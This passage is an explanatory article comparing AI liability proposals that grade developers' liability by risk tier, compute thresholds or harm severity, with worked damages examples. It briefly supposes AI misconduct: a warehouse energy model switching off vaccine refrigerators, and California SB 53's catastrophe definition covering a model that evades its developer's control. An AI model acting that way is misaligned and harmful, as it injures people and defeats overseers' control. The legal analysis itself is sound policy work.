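# Liability that rises with an AI model's risk tier

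## Concern levels and the basic rules of liability

Someone injured by a product or activity can usually sue whoever was responsible and recover money for the loss. This legal responsibility is called liability, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) already have it. Lawfare points out that everyone owes a duty of reasonable care to anyone their activities foreseeably put at risk, so a developer whose carelessness leads to physical harm can face a lawsuit without any new statute. Some proposals for governing advanced AI go further, sorting models into tiers, or concern levels, by how much harm they might do and increasing the developer's liability as the level rises.

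### How a tier scheme works

The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) announced one detailed tier scheme, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. The Center is a research organization in Washington, and the Act is a model bill, a finished draft that legislators may introduce, change or ignore. The blogger thezvi goes through the draft section by section in *RTFB* and quotes its definitions. Under the draft, a new federal agency would apply four concern levels.

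| Concern level | Which models fall in it | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Models with no capability likely to pose a major security risk; at first, any model that used less than 10^24 FLOP in its final training run | Nothing |
| Medium | Models with a small chance of acquiring such a capability; at first, any model at or above 10^24 FLOP that does not meet the test for a higher level | Register the training plan in advance and test the model every month |
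| High | Models with at least one capability that could pose a major security risk, or with capabilities at or very near the frontier of AI development | Obtain separate permits for hardware, training, possession of the model's weights, and deployment |
| Extremely high | Left open; the agency has 12 months from passage to write a definition | Left open; the agency has 30 months to write deployment requirements |

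A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one basic calculation between two numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. Training a model consists of vast numbers of them, and their total, as the JOLT Digest (2026) explains, measures the computational work that went into the model. The figure 10^24 is a one followed by 24 zeros. A thousand chips that each performed 10^15 operations a second would need between eleven and twelve days to get there. (FLOP per second, written FLOP/s, is a speed and not a total. Some proposals limit both.)

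Legislators like to use training compute because they can apply it before anyone has tested the model. The Future of Life Institute's *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (June 2024), a set of recommendations to Congress from a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, called training compute the best available predictor of a model's capabilities before testing. It also warned that a single threshold encourages developers to game it and will miss dangerous models as training becomes more efficient. That has begun to happen. Puri's *Small models, big threats* (2026) describes how capabilities that once required frontier systems have spread to models that need little compute.

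The Center's draft deals with the problem by treating 10^24 only as a starting point. Capabilities define the levels, and the monthly tests are meant to catch a model that turns out stronger than its compute suggested. If a medium-concern model scores 80% on any of the benchmarks listed in the bill (standard tests of what a model can do), it counts as high-concern, and the developer has to stop training and report it. The agency would also review the high-concern thresholds every year. The Future of Life Institute preferred several alternative triggers, any one of which would be enough, such as 10^25 FLOP, 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), or a given benchmark score.

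The top level is the weakest part of the draft. The draft lists factors for the agency to consider, such as whether developers have mathematical proof that a system is safely aligned and whether the system is inherently unable to help make weapons of mass destruction, but it does not define where the level begins. thezvi objected that the threshold could end up far too high or far too low, and readers can't tell which from the draft.

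### What a plaintiff has to prove

Most lawsuits over injuries fall under tort law. In the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil, a law professor at Touro University, said that a tort is basically any civil wrong other than a breach of contract: a car accident, a punch in the face, medical malpractice. The person who sues is the plaintiff, and the person or company being sued is the defendant. A plaintiff who wins receives compensatory damages, a sum meant to leave the plaintiff as well off as if the injury had never happened. In an American trial, the judge decides questions of law and the jury decides questions of fact, normally including the size of the award.

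The default rule is negligence, which makes people pay only for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* gives the example of a motorist who causes a fatal crash while looking at a phone. According to VCU Libraries' *Negligence Torts*, the plaintiff has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and failed to act as a reasonable person would have, and that this failure caused the injury. A phone record may be enough to prove the failure in a car crash, but it could be very hard to prove with an AI model. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that victims cannot prove carelessness when the design and safety decisions are hidden inside a few companies.

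A rebuttable presumption of negligence can ease that burden while keeping negligence as the standard. Once a developer's system has caused harm, the court assumes that the developer was careless, and the developer must then prove that it took reasonable care. Legislators can also make liability harder to establish. Fortune (2026) reported on an Illinois bill that would protect developers from liability unless they had caused the incident intentionally or recklessly. Recklessness means knowing about a serious risk and taking it anyway, so under such a rule developers would not be liable for ordinary carelessness.

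Under strict liability, a defendant is liable no matter how much care they took. The newsletter Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?* gives the example of a neighbor's dog that slips through the fence and damages a car. The neighbor pays, however well built the fence was. The car's owner still has to prove that there was damage and that the dog caused it, and causation can be the only point in dispute. Hyperdimensional recounts the suit of a California groundskeeper who developed cancer after a hose soaked him in weedkiller. A jury held the manufacturer liable although regulators rated the chemical an unlikely carcinogen. People who say that an AI model helped somebody else carry out an attack would also have to prove causation, even under strict liability.

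American courts impose strict liability on only some risky activities, including those classed as abnormally dangerous, or ultra-hazardous. The usual example is blasting, where a contractor who dynamites rock must pay for a neighbor's cracked wall even if the crew did everything right. Section 20 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law reproduced in Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability*, sets out the test. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. A risk can be highly significant because harm is likely or solely because it would be severe, as with running a nuclear power plant.

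The Future of Life Institute said in its 2024 recommendations that building a frontier AI model passes this test. Executives of the leading companies have spoken of catastrophic risk, models show behaviors that their developers did not anticipate, and only a handful of firms can afford the training. The last point is open to dispute because training frontier models is rare but using them is common, and a court could reasonably consider either. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, would drop the common-usage condition because he thinks strict liability controls danger better than negligence whether or not an activity is common. Weil classes whether an activity passes the test as a question of law, so without a statute a judge would decide it. A legislature could also settle it in advance by declaring the building of frontier models abnormally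 dangerous.

Product liability covers harm from defective goods. Suppose a toaster catches fire because of a badly placed wire. According to the Congressional Research Service, the owner has to prove that the defendant sold the toaster and was in the business of selling such things, that the toaster was already defective when sold, and that the defect caused the injury. The owner does not have to prove carelessness, so lawyers class product liability as a form of strict liability. But having to prove a defect brings back much of the argument about care. A defect can lie in the manufacture of one item, in the design of the whole line, or in a missing warning. Hyperdimensional notes that since 1998, guidance to American judges has been to weigh a design's risks against its usefulness, which is closer to negligence than to the rule about the dog. Copies of an AI model are identical, so most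 complaints about one would presumably concern its design.

The law is also unsettled on whether an AI model is a product. Sellers of services are generally liable only for negligence, and AI models often reach users as an online service. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), another model bill, would declare frontier models to be products.

### Who pays, and how much

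Joint and several liability determines how much a plaintiff can collect from each defendant, and it can go with either negligence or strict liability. Suppose two drivers race each other and hit a pedestrian, causing $100,000 of harm. A jury puts 70% of the responsibility on the first driver, who is bankrupt, and 30% on the second, who is not. Under several liability, each driver owes only their own share, so the pedestrian gets $30,000. Under joint and several liability, the pedestrian can collect the whole $100,000 from the second driver. That driver then has a claim against the first for the extra $70,000, called a right of contribution, but it is worth nothing here because the first driver is bankrupt. The plaintiff still has to prove that each defendant was liable, and can never collect more than the full loss. In an AI case, the two defendants might be the company that trained a model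 and another that adapted it for sale.

Punitive damages come on top of compensation. A landlord who rents out an apartment knowing that its boiler leaks carbon monoxide might have to pay them to a poisoned tenant. To win them under current American law, a plaintiff must show malice or recklessness, Weil explained on AXRP. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution requires punitive damages to be reasonable and proportionate to the harm, according to a summary on the legal website Justia.

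In most of these cases, the defendant is a company and its money is at stake. Personal liability puts an executive's or director's own assets or liberty at risk. For example, a site manager who orders a crew to remove a scaffold's guard rails to save time could be personally liable. Proposals for AI usually require proof of something worse than a mistake. In the appendixes to *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes imposing personal liability on executives and board members for gross negligence (an extreme lack of care) or willful misconduct.

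### Damages, fines and criminal penalties

In public debate, people use "liability" to mean three things: damages, fines and criminal penalties. Damages go to the people who were harmed, and they bring the case themselves. A fine, or civil penalty, goes to the state. A public official brings the case, and often nobody needs to have been hurt. A missing safety report can be enough. Criminal penalties can include prison. A public prosecutor brings the case and must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, including, in most cases, a guilty state of mind.

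One bill can contain all three. The Center for AI Policy listed civil and criminal liability measures as a single item in its announcement. Its draft makes it a felony to train a model after the agency has refused a permit, and thezvi gives the prison term as 10 to 25 years. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* uses New York's RAISE Act, with its civil penalties, as an example of AI liability. Specialists get confused too. Hyperdimensional admits to having shared in the confusion about liability during the debate over SB 1047, California's 2024 AI safety bill.

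The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) would let victims of a catastrophe sue for their losses. The state attorney general could separately seek civil penalties of up to $5 million per violation, and that cap would not apply if the harm hit critical infrastructure. Damages grow with the harm, whereas a company can budget for a capped penalty in advance. For a disaster that destroyed $1 billion of property, a $5 million penalty is half of one percent of the loss.

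### Permission before, payment after

A license is permission that a developer must have before it trains or releases a model, while liability applies after someone has been hurt. Drivers are subject to both: the state tests them before they may drive, and they can still be liable for a crash if they have a license. The high-concern level in the Center's 2024 draft is a licensing rule. A panel of three officials would review each application within 60 days, and a developer that went ahead without a permit would break the law even if its model never harmed anyone. Under a pure liability rule, a developer may release any model it likes, provided it is prepared to pay for the consequences.

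Officials can't write good license conditions unless they know what makes a model safe, and Weil doubts that anyone knows this yet, including the companies. He thinks the main advantage of liability is that the companies, which have most of the expertise, must work it out for themselves. But a lawsuit requires a surviving plaintiff, a working court and a defendant with money, and Weil accepts that the worst AI disasters might leave none of these. Licensing and liability can also overlap, since the agency in the Center's draft could require liability insurance for a permit.

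### The ladder

Graded proposals attach different tort rules to different tiers. In 2024, the Future of Life Institute outlined a presumption of negligence for developers of general-purpose models above roughly 10^23 FLOP, and strict liability above roughly 10^25 FLOP or an equivalent capability. Joint and several liability would apply to all of these models, alongside licensing. Aguirre's version goes further, making strict, joint and several liability the default for systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous, and adding personal liability for the worst conduct. Developers of weaker or demonstrably safe systems could return to ordinary fault-based rules. A given bill may not contain all of these rules, and tiers differ between texts. For example, a model trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP would start in the lowest level of the Center's scheme, but its developer would face a presumption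 of negligence under the Institute's.

A hypothetical case shows how liability changes as the concern level rises. A developer skips a $20 million precaution and releases a model that has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $50 billion in harm. The precaution would have halved that chance, and the harm occurs. Victims suing for negligence must prove that a reasonable developer would have paid for the precaution, but under strict liability they don't have to, and the developer would owe the $50 billion even if it had paid for the precaution. If liability is also joint and several, the victims can pursue whichever contributor to the model has the most money. Personal liability would add little to what they collect, because hardly any executive has that much money, but it threatens the person who decided to skip the precaution.

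Two questions remain about any scheme that raises liability with a model's risk tier. The first is whether each increase leads developers to take precautions they would otherwise have skipped, or mainly changes who pays afterwards. The second is whether the prospect of a lawsuit, however severe the liability rule, can substitute for a license when the harm may be larger than anyone can pay for.

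## Liability rules in the model bills of safety advocates

AI safety groups have written several model bills and outlines since 2023, and these differ in what triggers heavier liability. The trigger can be a fact about the model, such as the compute used to train it, or about an accident, such as the number of deaths. The differences are so large that the same accident could cost a careful developer billions of dollars under one text and nothing under another.

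### One rule for every developer

In 2023, the newly founded Center for AI Policy initially tied liability to the severity of the harm, proposing strict liability for severe harms from AI systems and a federal authority to license frontier AI development. *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), an action plan written at the company Gladstone AI for the US State Department to review, recommended a similar pairing. Its summary calls for a licensing agency and a liability regime covering accidents and weaponization at every level of the AI supply chain, but leaves open whether victims would have to prove carelessness.

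The Center for AI Policy says its *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) corresponds to that part of the plan. According to thezvi's summary of the bill's civil liability rules, in Section 14, developers would have a duty of care but would also be strictly liable, and jointly and severally liable with others. Both private victims and public officials could sue, and courts could add punitive damages. The section makes an exception for bona fide errors. Developers could not defend themselves by arguing that they released the model as open source, or that nobody could have foreseen its misalignment (roughly, that it would pursue goals its developer did not intend).

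Suppose a model meant to cut a warehouse's energy use switches off the refrigerators that hold vaccines. In an ordinary negligence suit, the developer might argue that no engineer could have predicted this. Section 14 would rule out that argument. A developer that had put the model online for free also could not avoid liability by arguing that someone else was running it.

The exception for bona fide errors might weaken the rule. Federal debt collection law uses the same phrase for a defense that protects a collector from liability for an unintentional violation if it had reasonable procedures for avoiding such errors. If the Center meant something similar, a developer could escape liability by proving that it had been careful, and the rule would be closer to a rebuttable presumption of negligence than to strict liability. That would also give the duty of care a purpose, since victims who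 can rely on strict liability do not need it.

The liability rules in Section 14 of the 2024 bill probably don't vary with the concern level. thezvi goes through the registration, testing and permit rules level by level, but describes the liability rules as applying to AI developers in general. The Center's announcement lists civil and criminal liability for non-compliance or misuse, which would depend on what somebody did, not on how the agency had classified the model. Only the criminal penalties clearly follow the levels, because most of them punish breaches of the permit rules, and low- and medium-concern systems need no permit.

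A flat rule is hard on developers of fairly harmless systems. The draft has a fast-track permit form of less than two pages for uses such as weather forecasting and fraud detection, but the developer of a weather model would apparently still be strictly liable if a bad forecast led to a shipwreck. thezvi supports strict liability in principle, but thought the draft's version was about as strict as it could sanely be and suspected it was too strict.

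The Center narrowed the bill a year later. The Responsible AI Act of 2025, as the Center for AI Policy (2025) describes it, exempts any developer that spends less than $1 billion on training and anyone who makes narrow AI with limited applications. The spending threshold is far higher than the 10^24 FLOP at which the 2024 draft's duties began. A thousand chips running at top speed would reach 10^24 FLOP in eleven to twelve days, and renting them would cost about $560,000 at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. Real chips run well below top speed, which might double or triple the cost, but a developer would still have to spend several hundred times as much before the 2025 bill applied.

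Developers above the spending threshold would need independent auditors to confirm their safeguards before they could get a deployment permit. The announcement's only sentence on liability is a promise of a standard of care and a clear framework for AI-related damages. Standards of care belong to negligence cases, so the wording may point to a retreat from strict liability, but this is weak evidence because the 2024 draft included both a duty of care and strict liability. The change of trigger is clearer, since the developer's spending now determines whether the bill applies. On its *Model Legislation* page, the Center for AI Policy calls the bill something like the minimum needed to protect humanity, but also invites legislators to split off small portions of it. A legislator could therefore adopt the liability rules without the permits, or the reverse.

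### A single switch beside five tiers

Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, which the Future of Life Institute published in 2025, presents tiers and liability rules in separate appendixes, and the rules do not match the tiers.

Appendix C contains Aguirre's default of strict, joint and several liability, which rests on classing highly general, capable and autonomous AI as an abnormally dangerous activity. The default covers operating such a system as well as training it, and the harm need not be large. Legislation would also say when a court could order a developer to stop work on a system with a high risk of public harm, which damages alone cannot do. A developer returns to ordinary fault-based liability if its system fits any one of five safe harbors:

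- **Low compute.** Training and running the model stay below a limit at least ten times lower than the caps that Aguirre proposes elsewhere. Those caps are 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^20 FLOP/s for running the model, so the limits could be at most 10^26 and 10^19.
- **Weak.** The system is roughly below human expert level at the tasks it is meant for.
- **Narrow.** It has a fixed and quite limited set of tasks, for which the developer specifically designed and trained it.
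- **Passive.** Even after modest modification, it has very little ability to take actions or carry out complex tasks without direct human involvement.
- **Safe.** The developer can prove that the system is safe, secure and controllable, or a risk analysis shows a negligible level of expected harm.

A developer can claim the compute safe harbor with credible estimates. To claim the others, it would need an approved safety case, a documented argument, open to outside review, that the system's risk is below a set level.

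Aguirre's way of counting compute closes a loophole involving distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. If the large model took 2 × 10^26 FLOP and the small one took 10^24, Aguirre adds the two, so the small model's training compute is 2.01 × 10^26 FLOP and it does not qualify for the safe harbor. Compute used for fine-tuning and preparing training data also counts.

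A table in Appendix D sorts AI systems into five risk tiers, mainly by how many of three qualities they have: autonomy, generality and intelligence. Aguirre counts GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, as strong only in generality. AlphaFold matches human experts at predicting the shapes of proteins but does nothing else. The table's last column applies the rules of Appendix C to each tier.

| Tier | Trigger | Before training | Before deployment | Liability |
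|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three qualities | Nothing | Nothing | Fault-based |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use | Fault-based |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits | Normally fault-based |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case, plus required features such as a killswitch that nobody can remove | Strict, joint and several, unless a safe harbor applies |
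| RT-4 | Above 10^27 FLOP for training or 10^20 FLOP/s for running | Prohibited | Prohibited | Strict, joint and several for anyone who breaks the ban, unless a safe harbor applies |

Regulatory duties increase with each risk tier, while liability changes only once. A developer that moves from RT-0 to RT-2 has to register its training, commission audits and get its safety case approved, but a person injured by its system normally has to prove fault at either tier.

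The one change in the liability rule does not fall exactly between RT-2 and RT-3. Compute is the clearest example. Suppose a developer finds a more efficient training method and builds a system that is strong in all three qualities with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The system is RT-3, so the developer needs official approval before training begins. But if the legislature set the compute limit at 10^26 FLOP and the system also runs slowly enough, the low-compute safe harbor applies and the developer is liable only for fault. As training methods improve, the safe harbor could cover more of the dangerous systems.

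The tiers and the safe harbor also measure ability differently. For the tiers, intelligence means matching human experts at the tasks a model does best (for a general model, across a broad range of them). For the safe harbor, a system is weak if it falls below expert level at the tasks it is *intended* for. A company might, for example, take a general, autonomous agent that matches experts in a wide range of fields, including programming and accounting, and sell it for handling customer complaints, at which it is mediocre. The agent would belong in RT-3, yet its developer could ask for the safe harbor for weak systems. A capable, general model that needs a person's approval every few steps may fall in between, not autonomous enough for strict liability but too active to count as passive.

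The safe harbor for safe systems could cause the most trouble. An RT-3 developer may deploy only with a safety case that guarantees a bounded risk of major harm. If officials also accepted the safety case as showing negligible expected harm, every lawfully deployed RT-3 system would return to fault-based liability. Strict liability would then apply mainly to developers who had already broken the law. Officials could avoid this by demanding stronger evidence for the safe harbor than for deployment, but Aguirre does not say how much stronger it should be.

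The trigger for RT-4, the top tier, is "any model that also exceeds" one of the two caps. If "also" means that the model must be strong in all three qualities as well, a huge weather model would be legal. If it doesn't, the model would be illegal, but its developer could still use the safe harbor for narrow systems if sued. Aguirre proposes that companies, nonprofits and government agencies work out the definitions together, which could fix most of these problems. They would still have to decide whether liability should rise in one step or several.

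### Strict liability only after a catastrophe

The Future of Life Institute (2024) recommended two steps of liability to the Senate, a presumption of negligence and then strict liability, both based on a model's compute or capability. For deepfakes, it instead recommended civil or criminal liability for developers and providers according to the kind of harm done.

By July 2026, the Institute had changed its approach. It published two model bills for state legislatures, and in the AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act, or ARCH Act, strict liability depends on how bad the accident was. The Future of Life Institute defines catastrophic harm as any of the following:

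- the deaths of 100 or more people
- substantial injury or illness in 500 or more people
- more than $1 billion in property damage
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, with no number attached

Under the ARCH Act, the deaths and injuries can come from one event or from everything that a developer's models do over any 12 months. Property damage also adds up over 12 months. A hundred unrelated deaths from bad medical advice could therefore count as a catastrophe. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires fewer deaths but, unlike the ARCH Act, limits how they can happen. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), it defines a catastrophic risk by 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction; committed,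 without meaningful human intervention, a cyberattack or an act that would be a crime for a human; or evaded the control of its developer or user.

The ARCH Act also has a test that applies before any harm occurs. A defendant must have conducted or directed a training run above 10^26 FLOP, and must develop, maintain or control a frontier model. The draft puts the figure in brackets so that each state can choose its own. A frontier model must be able to work in at least two domains of human thought, such as language and planning, and be capable of causing a catastrophe. This excludes single-task tools. The act also does not cover universities, users, cloud providers or companies that only build products on someone else's model, although other laws still apply to them.

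If both tests are met, the developer is liable regardless of fault, jointly and severally with any other frontier developers that contributed to the model. It can't defend itself by arguing that the model acted autonomously, unexpectedly or against its design. It can still argue that its model did not cause the harm, that the harm was too small, or that it isn't a frontier developer. Victims can sue alone or as a class, and terms of service cannot force them into arbitration. They have six years to sue from when they discovered the injury or should have discovered it. The state's law would apply if a resident was hurt or if anyone in the state had access to the model, so one state's law could in principle cover most developers in the world.

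The draft declares the development, training and release of frontier models to be an abnormally dangerous activity under the state's common law, regardless of the size of the harm. Another section preserves all existing common-law claims. Ten people injured in a small accident could therefore argue that the declaration makes the developer strictly liable to them too, just as a blasting contractor is strictly liable for a single cracked wall. The Future of Life Institute evidently does not intend this, since its summary of the bill says that frontier development is ultra-hazardous only when it leads to catastrophic harm. A legislature that agreed should write that condition into the declaration.

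The clause on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, also needs work. It makes a developer strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use or adaptation within five years of release. The general rule also covers developers that release weights, but it does not require the harm to be foreseeable or set a time limit. A court would therefore have to decide whether the special clause protects these developers after five years or only adds to their liability under the general rule.

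The bill's most serious gap may be its treatment of misuse by criminals. The Institute's summary gives help with a bioweapon as its main example of frontier AI going wrong. In such a case, the developer would argue that the terrorist caused the deaths. No clause in the bill rules out that defense, although the bill does stop developers from blaming the model. In its advice to Congress, LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, recommended that developers and some deployers be strictly liable for attacks on critical infrastructure and for harm from biological, chemical and similar weapons, to deter malicious use.

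### Liability for a defective model

The Institute's other bill, the Frontier AI Product Liability Act, covers smaller accidents. It defines a frontier model as one that works across at least two domains and could cause even one death, substantial injury, severe psychological harm or disruption of infrastructure if it operated without meaningful human control. The bill treats the developer as the manufacturer, even when users reach the model only through the internet.

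Under the bill, victims must prove that the model was defective. Courts consider whether a person could understand what the model was doing and stop it in time, and whether the developer protected the weights from theft, monitored the model after release, and tested its safeguards against attempts to get around them. A stop button counts for little if nobody could realistically have pressed it before the damage happened. Developers must keep records of tests and incidents for at least six years. If they fail to produce them, the court may assume that the missing records would have hurt their case, which helps victims who lack access to the company's internal information.

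As in other design-defect cases, many of these questions are about care, because the bill requires *reasonable* safety protocols and *reasonable* testing. Unlike the other texts, it also requires more as the danger rises, though it has no tiers above its entry threshold. Protocols must be commensurate with the model's capabilities, and controls must suit its level of autonomy. Approval of each action might be the right control for a chatbot, while an agent that works alone for hours would need limits set at the design stage, continuous monitoring and a way to halt it.

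A developer can avoid liability by proving that someone else substantially altered the model and that the alteration caused the harm. An alteration does not count as substantial if it is ordinary fine-tuning, or if the developer knew or should have known that releasing the model would make it possible. Following government rules or industry practice is not a complete defense. The bill would also apply to harm from models released before it became law.

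The ARCH Act's definition of a developer requires both a training run above 10^26 FLOP and control of a frontier model, while the product liability bill's definition requires only one of these. A startup that used 10^24 FLOP to distill a dangerous model from a larger one would be outside the ARCH Act, although the larger model's developer could still be liable. Under the product liability bill, the startup would count as a manufacturer. That bill is therefore better suited to a world in which small models keep catching up with large ones.

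The table compares the Institute's three proposals.

| | 2024 recommendations | ARCH Act | Frontier AI Product Liability Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Model above roughly 10^23 FLOP for the first step; above roughly 10^25 FLOP or an equivalent capability for the second | Catastrophic harm from a frontier model whose developer has used more than 10^26 FLOP in a training run | Harm from a defective frontier model |
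| Standard | Presumption of negligence, then strict liability | Strict liability | Product liability |
| Defenses | Proof of reasonable care at the first step; care is no defense at the second | No causation, harm below the threshold, or not a frontier developer; care is no defense | No defect, no causation, or a substantial alteration by someone else |
| Who may sue | Victims, as in other tort cases | Anyone who suffered catastrophic harm, alone or in a class action, and the state attorney general | Anyone who can already sue under the state's product liability law |

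Together, the 2026 bills base liability on the severity of the harm. Victims have to prove a defect after an ordinary accident but not after a catastrophe. The Institute's 2024 proposal based liability on how advanced the model was, so a single injury from a sufficiently advanced system could lead to strict liability.

### Triggers before and after the harm

Suppose an online clinic uses a frontier model, trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, to recommend drug doses. The model makes an error that no reasonable test would have caught, and 60 patients die. The 2024 recommendations would hold the developer strictly liable. Aguirre's rules would do the same if the model is general, capable and autonomous enough and no safe harbor applies. So would the Center's 2024 bill, unless the error counts as bona fide. The ARCH Act would not, because 60 deaths are too few to trigger strict liability. The families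 would then have to prove negligence, which they can't, or a defect. They might be able to prove a defect if the product liability bill had also passed and no doctor had to approve each dose.

If the same developer's models cause 40 more deaths elsewhere within 12 months, the total reaches 100. The developer then becomes strictly liable under the ARCH Act for all 100 deaths, including the first 60, even though nothing about the original error has changed.

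A developer can find out which tier a model will fall into before release by measuring its training compute and running the required tests, then decide whether the model is worth the extra liability. It can also avoid a higher tier without making the model safer, for example by stopping training at 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP when the threshold is 10^26. Capability tests are harder to evade, but someone has to design them and predict which abilities matter. If those predictions are wrong, even the most dangerous models may be placed in a low tier.

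A trigger based on harm means nobody has to guess in advance how dangerous a model is. If a supposedly minor model kills 100 people, the deaths show that it was dangerous. A developer can stay below the threshold only by causing less harm, or by persuading a court that it did. This kind of trigger should also lead to fewer lawsuits. A 2025 LawAI commentary argues that excessive litigation is least worrying where the trigger for liability is clear and rare, as with extreme risks, and most worrying in fields such as healthcare, where people are often injured even when everyone has met the standard of care. That is a good argument for the ARCH Act's high threshold, though it fits single disasters better than deaths that add up over a year.

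Strict liability usually covers small harms as well as disasters. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the example of a neighbor's pet tiger that bites off someone's hand. The neighbor has to pay for the injury, however careful they were. If the law covered only tigers that had injured 500 people, most owners would not be held liable until it was far too late. The early, smaller accidents with AI are also the ones in which victims are alive to sue and developers can afford to pay. A rule that applies only to catastrophes excludes those accidents from strict liability and relies on developers to take the remote prospect of paying damages seriously.

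The ARCH Act combines the two approaches by using both a harm trigger and the 10^26 compute test. The compute test keeps small companies out of court, which may help the bill politically. It also brings back the problem that the harm trigger was supposed to solve, since a company that had never used that much compute would not be strictly liable even if its model killed thousands of people.

### What changes at each threshold

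Suppose the developer facing a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of $50 billion in harm does take the $20 million precaution, and could pay whatever it owed. A 1-in-2,000 chance remains, which averages $25 million of harm a year.

| Rule | Average yearly damages for this careful developer |
|---|---|
| Negligence, if courts always recognize its care | $0 |
| Presumption of negligence, if it fails to prove its care one time in five | $5 million |
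| Strict liability | $25 million |

Under the Institute's 2024 tiers, liability would increase in two steps, the second larger. Under Aguirre's rules, it would rise by the full $25 million at once, when the system lost its last safe harbor, which could happen after one more day of training. Liability would rise less for a developer that had skipped the precaution, because victims might already have been able to prove negligence. Most of the extra liability falls on careful developers and on careless ones whose negligence victims could not have proved.

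The ARCH Act would treat this $50 billion risk the same way Aguirre does, provided the developer and model met its entry tests. Strict liability would apply only after the harm, but the developer could foresee before release that it would owe the full amount. The two approaches differ on smaller accidents. A 1-in-10 yearly chance of $500 million in property damage, for example, has an average harm of $50 million a year, the same as the original example before the precaution. Aguirre's rules would make a developer strictly liable for both risks, but under the ARCH Act the smaller, more frequent accident would normally not trigger strict liability. A company with $30 million to spend on safety would therefore have a reason to spend it on preventing the rarer disaster, even if the same money would prevent more damage from smaller accidents. The product liability bill would reduce this bias,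 but only for accidents that victims could trace to a defect.

Liability under the ARCH Act also jumps at the threshold. If a careful developer's model does $990 million of property damage and no other harm that year, the developer may owe nothing. If the damage is $1.01 billion, it owes the full amount, not only the part above $1 billion. This gives the developer a strong reason to contain an accident while it is unfolding, but also a reason to dispute afterwards any damage that takes the total past $1 billion, or the hundredth death. Each victim's right to compensation without proof of fault would therefore depend on how much harm other people had suffered.

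A legislature could lower the numbers in the harm threshold, although liability would still jump at the new threshold. It could also presume negligence for harm somewhat below the threshold, as the Institute once proposed for models somewhat below the frontier. That would add a middle step to the ARCH Act, and the families of the 60 patients would no longer have to prove what went wrong inside the company. But a developer that could show it had taken reasonable care would still owe them nothing.

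## Risk-graded liability in legislatures

Legislators have been more cautious than the advocacy groups. A few have proposed heavier liability for riskier AI systems, but with at most two levels, and the main liability proposals in the US Congress don't grade by risk.

### Rhode Island's single threshold

The Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (H 5224, 2025) would make developers of the largest models strictly liable to non-users. It covers a model if training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. A company that fine-tunes such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, becomes the developer of a new covered model. Copies and lightly modified versions of covered models are also covered.

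Under the cost test, whether the bill covers a model depends partly on how efficiently its developer uses chips. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^26 operations on chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second would cost about $56 million at full speed and about $111 million at half speed. A run slightly above 10^26 operations would therefore fall outside the bill in the first case and inside it in the second, even if the resulting models were identical. More models would also fall outside the bill as computing got cheaper.

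Although the liability is called "strict", the victim has to prove that the model did something that would count as negligence, an intentional tort (a deliberate wrong such as trespass) or a crime if a human adult had done it. The victim must also prove that this conduct caused the injury, and that neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended it or could have anticipated it. Defamation is excluded.

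American law has long had a similar rule for employers. If a bakery's driver carelessly runs someone over, the bakery normally pays, however well it chose and trained the driver, but it owes nothing if the driver did nothing wrong. H 5224 treats the model like the driver, so the developer is liable only if the model's conduct was wrongful, and the developer's own care is irrelevant.

Many torts and crimes require a particular state of mind, a requirement that is hard to apply to software. Under the bill, if a person who acted as the model did would have had that state of mind, the court presumes that the model had it. The developer can try to rebut the presumption, but not by arguing that AI systems can't have mental states.

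A developer can defend itself by showing either that the model met the standard of care for humans who do the same job or that the harm came from a "capabilities failure". The bill uses this term for cases where the model performed worse than the user expected but did nothing that would be wrongful in a human. For example, an X-ray model might miss a tumor that a careful radiologist could also have missed. The first defense seems to repeat what the victim already has to prove, since conduct that is negligent in a human can't also meet the human standard. That defense may matter mainly for jobs with their own professional standards.

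H 5224 would help the families of the 60 patients killed by the online clinic's dosing error, who can't prove that the developer was negligent. They would have a claim if a doctor who chose those doses would have been negligent, whether 60 people had died or one. But they would have no claim if the patients had typed their symptoms into the model themselves, because the bill protects only non-users.

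The human standard is also a low one for a model that is already better than people. If a medical model makes half as many mistakes as doctors do, and a cheap precaution would halve them again, H 5224 gives its developer little reason to take the precaution, while ordinary negligence law might give it more.

Representatives Carson, Spears and Cotter introduced the bill on January 29, 2025, and the House referred it to its Judiciary Committee. It did not become law.

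### Two levels in Europe and Brazil

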